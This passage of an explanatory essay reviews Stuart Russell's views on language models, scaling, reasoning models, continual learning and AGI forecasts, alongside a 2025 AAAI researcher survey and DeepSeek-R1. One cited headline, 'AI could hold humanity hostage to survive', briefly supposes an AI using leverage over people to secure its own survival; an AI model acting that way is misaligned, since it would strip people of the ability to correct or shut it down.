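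Companies get around this by letting a model keep notes and read them later. Notes work well for facts. A model that helps an accountant can write down that one client always sends his invoices late. Notes work less well for the thousands of small corrections that turn a trainee into a good accountant, because she couldn't write most of them down.

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it, but this changes the same weights that hold what the model has already learned and can damage that earlier learning. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, a model trained to imitate solutions to mathematical problems got much worse at following instructions. Mixing old material into the new training data, or changing only a few weights for each new fact, can reduce the damage. Somebody still has to decide what is worth learning, though, and a model that learned from every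 user would also learn their mistakes.

Models build on earlier models. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared while making R1, and they became strong reasoners too. Knowledge accumulates from one model to the next, a little as it does between generations of people. But engineers choose the examples and start the training, so the company does the cumulative learning. After six months of use in an accountant's office, a model has gained no knowledge beyond what is in its notes.

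### What Russell has said since ChatGPT

Russell took language models seriously from early on but did not think they were enough. In May 2023 he told CNN they were one piece of a jigsaw puzzle, but nobody knew the shape of the piece or how to fit it to the others, because nobody knew what went on inside the models. He had mostly been sceptical of them as a route to real intelligence, but he thought it a "pretty shocking development" that respected scientists had seen sparks of AGI in GPT-4.

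By early 2025 he thought progress had slowed. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, he called the gains from scaling since GPT-4 "incremental and expensive". He objected that companies were training enormous circuits, in which signals pass once from input to output. He argued that a circuit has to store a general idea in many separate pieces, so it ends up as "a glorified lookup table" with gaps. He pointed out that ordinary players could beat supposedly superhuman Go programs by building a large ring of stones, which the programs misjudge.

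The Go example shows that a system can score very highly and still have a gap. But the objection about circuits applies only partly to reasoning models. A model that writes out its thoughts runs the same circuit again for every token and reads what it has already written. It can therefore state a rule once and apply it to one stone after another, which a single pass through the circuit may be too short to do. Russell seems to accept some of this. In *TI pioneer*, a November 2026 interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, he says that some questions, like some chess moves, are too hard to answer in half a millisecond, so a system needs time to think.

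He still suspects that circuits are the wrong thing to train. People wired up circuits to do calculations before the Second World War, he told ERR, but gave that up as soon as they could write programs. Researchers now train circuits because programs are very hard to improve gradually, since a small change usually breaks them. He would like somebody to invent a programming language in which small changes can steadily improve a program, and complains that hardly anyone is looking for one.

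Russell's forecasts have changed more than his theory. In an undated World Economic Forum interview (GoTranscript, *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*), he called himself a little more conservative than the experts whose median estimate for the arrival of general-purpose AI was about 2045. In February 2026 he still thought several major breakthroughs were missing. Yet late that year he told a summit in India that AGI was one to four years away, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*.

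Mint paraphrases that forecast, so it is hard to know what Russell meant. He may expect the breakthroughs soon, or think that machines will find them, or no longer think they are all necessary. AI's work in mathematics impressed him. He told the summit that an OpenAI system had solved 400 of the 4,000 most important problems in a few days, and in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* he says that AI systems are "already better mathematicians than all the math professors". Computers can check many answers in mathematics, and *DeepSeek-R1* had predicted that machines would overtake people first in subjects where such checking is possible.

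### The survey of 2025

In early 2025 most of Russell's colleagues shared his doubts about scaling. For a report on the future of the field, an panel of 24 researchers convened by the AAAI surveyed 475 others, about 76% of whom thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the companies' optimism, citing Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's view that AGI could arrive as early as 2026.

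The result is less solid than it looks. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities, while companies were building the largest models. Respondents could also choose which topics to cover, and only 31% of them, or about 147 people, answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, according to AAAI. If the questions on AGI attracted a similar share, the 76% would be about 112 people.

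Some of that spring's reasons for pessimism didn't last. Live Science reported that test scores had levelled off and that GPT-5 had never appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and in little more than a year the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about one hour to at least 16 hours. But this progress doesn't prove the majority wrong, because the survey didn't define "current approaches". The panel worked from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025, as training on reasoning was spreading. Readers can argue that scaling alone wasn't enough if they count that training as a new approach, or that most respondents underestimated existing methods if they count it as current.

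### Old ideas in larger machines

The same ambiguity affects Russell's claim that the missing breakthroughs had "nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines". A supporter can say that the breakthroughs came much as he predicted. There were only a few (the transformer, next-word training and reinforcement learning on reasoning), and none is specific to one subject. A transformer can learn from chess games, poems or protein sequences. DeepSeek's algorithm is the same whether the question is about geometry or code. Nobody built these systems by combining narrow ones, such as a translator and a chess engine.

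But the first two of these ideas already existed when Russell spoke to Ford in 2018. Russell told ERR that the fourth edition of his textbook, which he and Peter Norvig put together in 2019, already explained how to build transformers and train them on huge amounts of text. It included samples from GPT-2, which wrote grammatical paragraphs that nobody expected to be true. He said that in a fifth edition he would add that the models are larger, learn from much more data, and now have further training and can reason. He didn't think this would be a very large revision.

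That is strong evidence against his remark, at least for language. Between GPT-2 and the first models that could discuss a chemistry problem sensibly, researchers mostly made an existing design larger and trained it on more text. Russell could still call the transformer the breakthrough, but it took data and computing power to turn it into the ability he had asked for.

Reasoning is a closer case. DeepSeek's algorithm is a simpler version of one from 2017, and the practice of getting models to write out their steps dates from around 2022. Combining the two and rewarding only the final answer was a new but modest idea. DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1-Zero at only $202,000, or 101,000 hours on graphics chips at $2 an hour. But that leaves out the base model, which had to be trained on trillions of tokens before it could produce any right answers to reward. Neither the idea nor the scale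 of the base model would have been enough alone. Russell's remark has held up best on cumulative learning, since models have grown enormously without starting to learn from the work they do.

None of this required anyone to explain how a trained model thinks. Russell told CNN in 2023 that he could say how to make a language model but not how it worked. According to Futurism, he later said it was misplaced to invest so much in scaling without a comparable effort to understand it. By November 2026 he was a little more satisfied, and told ERR that people understood further training and reasoning fairly well in outline but lacked a detailed theory. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three things needed to get a model to reason: hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computing power. It doesn't list a theory of reasoning, though someone did have to know what a right answer was.
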